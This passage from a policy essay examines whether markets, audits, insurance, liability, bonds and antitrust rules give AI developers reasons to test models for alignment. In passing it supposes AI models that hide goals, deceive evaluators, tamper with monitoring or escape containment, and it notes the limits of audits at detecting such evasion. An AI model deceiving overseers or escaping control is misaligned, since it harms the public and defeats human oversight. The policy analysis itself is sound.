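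The cloud companies have the skill to check AI models. Amazon's researchers found the weakness that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But all three have also invested in Anthropic and earn money when it sells more, so they have a conflict of interest in protecting its other customers.

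The US government has shown that a buyer can set terms for a model's behaviour in a contract. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to charge the supplier for removing a model that breaks those terms. The requirement concerns political bias, but an agency could use the same kind of clause to prohibit a model from deceiving people or evading oversight.

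On military work, by contrast, the government wanted fewer restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

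Some consumers rewarded Anthropic's refusal. Within days of Trump's order, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Consumers could see what Anthropic had refused to do and what it stood to lose, but they have no comparable way to see how thoroughly a company tests its models for hidden goals.

Enforcing its own rules would also cost Anthropic sales. According to the prospectus, 5 to 7% of revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. At third-quarter revenue, that share is $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. Some experts think much of it comes from rivals who query Claude in bulk to train their own models. If so, Anthropic has a commercial reason to give up that revenue.

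### Staff who object or leave

AI researchers are scarce and valuable, which gives them some power over their employers. Anthropic, for example, earns about $6.6 million a year per employee. The clearest success for staff came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

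Staff don't always push for caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many of the employees also stood to profit from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt.

Jan Leike jointly led the OpenAI team that was promised 20% of the company's computing power. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to new products, and then joined Anthropic. The departures that spring led to one concrete change. After reports that OpenAI could cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it, the company gave up that power. This let later leavers speak more freely but did not add any testing.

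Anthropic has lost staff over the same tension. The State of AI reports that an employee named Coxon, who had joined earlier in 2026 because of the company's safety reputation, resigned and told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. A reputation for safety strengthens a company by attracting careful researchers, but the companies they leave have fewer people to argue for delay.

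### The November statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its safety image to win over investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with people who want AI built as fast as possible. By 24 November, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

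One of the organisers' charges is that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The policy had committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. The new version dropped the commitments to pause even if rivals did not, and relied more on published plans and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while competitors went ahead.

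Kaplan's argument is strong if a less careful developer would otherwise take the lead. It also means that the original promise was weakest when keeping it would have been expensive, which was the situation it was written for. No customer or investor could hold Anthropic to the promise, and withdrawing it did no visible damage. The company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, no doubt mostly because its sales were growing fast.

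The November statement had no visible effect on the share sale either. Anthropic set the price the same day, when most investors would already have placed their orders. The statement also doesn't name any step Anthropic could take to satisfy its critics, and a coalition that includes both safety campaigners and accelerationists would have found it hard to agree on one.

### Safety ratings

Two organisations have published grades that let outsiders compare developers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores how well companies manage risk.

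| Developer | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

Both rank Anthropic narrowly ahead of OpenAI, but they differ on whether Google DeepMind or Meta does better. The institute gave no company more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people. Anthropic got the institute's highest score, yet Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, later signed the statement against the company. The two judgements are consistent, because the highest-scoring company can still be unsafe.

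Federal crash ratings changed what carmakers built because the government crash-tested the cars itself. These AI ratings are based mainly on what companies publish or tell the graders, so a developer can improve its grade by writing a better policy. That may be worth doing, but it costs far less than checking whether a model is aligned.

### Whether a safety reputation pays

Anthropic's critics and admirers agree that its reputation for safety is worth money. That reputation helped recruit Coxon, and many businesses presumably prefer a supplier that seems careful. It also gives Anthropic more to lose if somebody exposes a false claim it has made, since investors punish deception much more heavily than harm to strangers. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to be accurate, and its prospectus is unusually frank.

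The reward for the expensive work behind the reputation is much weaker. Buyers of AI can't tell a thoroughly tested model from one that only comes with good documents, which is the problem Anderson described for buyers of secure software. The customers who left or hesitated in the third quarter seem to have reacted to things they could judge for themselves, such as how well the models worked.

Thorough testing can even make a developer look worse, because a company that finds and discloses a hidden goal in its model gets bad press that a rival avoids by testing less.

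## Proposals to create the missing pressure

Some proposals would give buyers and regulators better evidence of how careful each AI developer is. Others would raise the cost of carelessness or reduce the cost of taking care. Most have not been put into practice.

### Audits graded by depth of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party audits of whole companies, covering their security, the models staff use internally and how managers make safety decisions. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, depending largely on how much the auditor could see.

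| Level | Auditor's access | Length | What an outsider could conclude | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Standard tests of this system did not find the dangerous ability they looked for | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Months | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its own release rules in the cases checked | Secret training runs, problems outside the sample |
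| 3, high | Every model, and authority to examine any decision | Several years | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Continuous | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

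Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. Anthropic took in about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so an hour's revenue would probably pay for a year of the deepest audit. Developers have more to fear from sharing their secrets or getting a bad result than from paying for the audit.

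Brundage and colleagues accept that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. They also want urgent research into other ways of paying auditors.

By January 2026 a few pilots had reached level 1. Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and that levels 3 and 4 might be feasible in 2027 if large investments began soon. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic may get deeper access than level 1 requires, but the companies invited them and no law requires the arrangement to continue.

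### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments create a market in oversight, an idea they call regulatory markets. The government would set the required level of safety and license private verifiers. Each developer would have to hire one, and the verifiers would compete to write and apply the detailed standards. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster. Dean Ball's version, in Hyperdimensional's *putting private governance into action*, also aims to give companies more certainty about how existing law applies to AI.

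Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would shop for the most lenient verifier, as banks shopped for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. But officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers, and supporters want the scheme because they think officials lack that expertise.

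This proposal has gone further in legislatures than the others. According to Weil, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits.

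### Compulsory insurance

Weil proposes giving the verifiers' job to insurers. The government would require each frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance and would check that insurers could pay claims. An insurer would study the developer's models, test results and release plans, hiring specialists where necessary. It would charge more for higher risks and for anything it could not assess. It would also reprice the policy when the developer began a major training run or released a model's weights. An insurer that misjudged a developer would have to pay the claims.

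Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on electrical goods. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks the arrangement still works because a bad appliance usually hurts the person who bought it. That reason may not apply to AI, since a model that escapes may hurt people who have never used it.

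Insurance puts pressure on developers only if they expect to lose in court. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that premiums will stop reflecting the risk if the law does not hold developers liable for harm. They also oppose liability shields like the one in SB 813, because a shielded company has no reason to take precautions beyond those required to qualify for the shield.

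### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

Trout proposes a narrower scheme. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, such as biological attacks or critical infrastructure failures. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover. The law would bar captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent company), because Google and Microsoft would otherwise insure themselves and no outsider would inspect them.

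Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of that amount. He expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million, so he proposes that the government encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they could not agree, the government would make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, at higher premiums.

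Even at a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, little more than Anthropic's revenue for a day. The mutual could refuse to cover a developer that lacked a particular safeguard, as some cyber insurers refuse companies without multi-factor login. Its inspectors could include engineers on loan from the developers, as INPO's teams include staff from other nuclear operators. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) adds that members would review one another's incidents and pool their safety research.

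With so few members, the insurer could examine each one closely. It would also keep the benefit of its safety research, since no competing insurer could use the findings to undercut it. But a handful of policies does little to spread risk. If five members each paid $200 million a year, a single $2 billion claim would use up two years of their combined premiums.

Rivalry is a bigger problem because AI developers, unlike the utilities that founded INPO, compete for customers. A developer might fear that a rival's visiting engineer would take home its training methods. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that many of the largest American law firms own mutual insurers together even though they compete fiercely. A mutual could also have only its own permanent staff do the most sensitive inspections.

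Weil and Trout disagree about whether insurers should compete. Weil expects competition to produce accurate prices, because an insurer that charges too little loses money. Trout expects insurers entering a new market to charge too little at first to win customers and gather claims data. Trout is probably right about catastrophes, because an insurer could undercharge for covering them for years before receiving a claim.

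Trout argues that even if insurers lack data on AI catastrophes, a crude premium based on the size of a company's operations would make rapid expansion more expensive. He found that insurers have priced known dangers such as reactor accidents fairly well, but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long pandemic shutdowns. The American government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes doing the same for severe AI events, which would be a cheap first step.

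The amount of cover also limits what an insurer would demand. The $1 billion programme in the earlier worked example cut the chance of an accident by 0.9 percentage points. An insurer that would owe at most $2 billion would save only $18 million in expected claims, so it would have no financial reason to insist on the programme, though it might well insist on an audit costing a few million. Weil accepts that insurers have too little at stake in the worst catastrophes and wants public oversight of those risks. He adds that strong containment, close monitoring and protection against theft reduce both insurable and uninsurable risks.

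The mutual was still only a proposal in September 2026.

### Changes to liability

Trout warns that if courts judge negligence by the industry's own standards, an insurer covering the whole industry has a reason to keep those standards low. Strict liability would remove that reason, but adopting it would probably require a statute.

Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after a near-catastrophe. Suppose one escape in every 1,000 would lead to a disaster costing $500 billion more than the developer could pay. Charging the developer $500 million after each escape would make it bear that cost in advance. But if the escape did $5 million of damage, the award would be 100 times the compensation. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. However, in 1993 it upheld a $10 million award in a case with only $19,000 of actual damages,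 partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. A harder problem is that a judge would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 figure with almost no evidence.

Friedman would make developers liable for one another. If one caused $50 billion of harm and could pay only $30 billion, the others would have to pay the remaining $20 billion. A formula would divide that sum according to each company's risk, estimated from measures such as computing power and revenue. A company assigned 40% of the shortfall would owe $8 billion, so it would have good reason to watch the others.

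Sharing costs can create moral hazard, as it may among American nuclear operators. Friedman therefore proposes that rivals pay only after the company at fault has run out of money. This preserves each company's incentive to be careful, though he worries that a less scrupulous buyer could acquire a bankrupt company's models. The formula also relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size better than its care, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Friedman's scheme would also need legislation.

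### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly fee called a coupon. If a defined disaster occurs, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

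The coupon has to cover the loss investors expect and reward them for taking the risk:

coupon = expected yearly loss × (1 + risk multiple)

The article assumes an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6 for such an unfamiliar risk, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

Suppose two developers each want $100 million of cover, and investors ask for 10% a year from the first and 15% from the second. With a multiple of 4, investors expect to lose 2% a year on the first bond and 3% on the second. They therefore think a disaster is 50% more likely at the second developer, which pays $5 million a year more. Anyone could see that difference in the market prices without inside information about either company.

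But investors might consider both developers equally risky and understand the second less well. An expected loss of 2% with a multiple of 6.5 also gives 15%. The article suggests that if nobody would buy a bond, the risk might be higher than regulators had assumed, but buyers might also stay away because they could not tell when the bond would pay out. The price also doesn't reflect how bad a disaster could become, because investors who have lost their whole stake lose nothing more if the disaster gets worse.

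A court judgment would be a reliable trigger for payment but a slow one. A measured event, such as an AI system gaining control of a set amount of resources, would be a faster trigger but might not cover the disaster that actually happens. The plan also needs an independent index of each developer's safety so that safer companies pay less, and building a credible one would require outside audits.

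### Tax credits and government purchasing

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) favours rewards, partly because they are more likely to be adopted under a government hostile to regulation. One proposed reward is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. That law encouraged drug companies to study rare diseases, which they could already afford to do but found unprofitable. Arbel thinks AI developers can likewise afford safety research but spend the money elsewhere, and reports that the OpenAI team promised 20% of the company's computing power got 1 or 2%.

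A company could claim the credit for work that mainly makes its models more capable. Arbel replies that auditors could check the claims, and that developers already spend so much on capabilities that a modest subsidy is not worth an elaborate scheme. But a developer would need no elaborate scheme to claim the credit for feedback training it was going to do anyway. A modest credit would also do little to encourage the most expensive assurance. The firm with $20 billion in the worked example valued its $1 billion programme at $0.18 billion, so the credit would have to cover 82% of the cost.

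Arbel would also give customers who use certified models a tax credit of perhaps 10% of what they spend. Foreign developers would then want certificates too, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits.

Government purchasing could start sooner. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defence. An agency could require a level 2 audit in its next contract, just as RATP required proof in one of its contracts. The agency would need staff who could understand the results, and it would have to want them. Some agencies may not, since the Pentagon used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions in its dispute with Anthropic.

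### Antitrust limits on agreed slowdowns

If all developers agreed to slow down and spend more time on assurance, none would fall behind the others. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging developers to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions worth less (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI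 and Google violated antitrust laws*). The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough to prove one.

Amodei had asked the government to mediate such talks or at least make them possible. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies then sought a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

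Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep out competitors. Another cited a 1978 case in which engineers had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low bids led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against the loss of competition.

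The Justice Department could give guidance in a business review letter, in which it tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission are also updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, but unlike an exemption, it cannot stop customers from suing.

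The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing test methods or research on containment is less risky because each company remains free to compete. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An agreement to limit the development of more powerful models, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November, would be riskier (do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*). Even with legal protection, such a deal would face competition from abroad, pressure for profits and opposition from President Trump (Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

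### What could start before anyone can measure alignment

| Proposal | Possible with existing methods | Needs better ways to measure alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Repeating a company's tests and checking whether it followed its own rules | Concluding that a model has no hidden goals |
| Licensed verifiers | Certifying security, containment and incident reporting | Certifying that a model is aligned |
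| Compulsory or mutual insurance | Refusing cover to developers without certain safeguards | Charging less for better-aligned models |
| Catastrophe bonds | Small bonds that pay out after a measurable event | An index that compares how well aligned developers' models are |
| Tax credits and purchasing | Contracts that require an audit | Credits for using models certified as not deceptive |

Deeper access alone would not fill the right-hand column. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a level 3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. Joint liability avoids part of this difficulty because a court acts after the harm, so it has to decide what happened rather than predict what a model might do.

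Starting with the measurable safeguards, however, would give a developer a reason to move researchers from searching for hidden goals to strengthening containment, because only the containment work would lower its premium.
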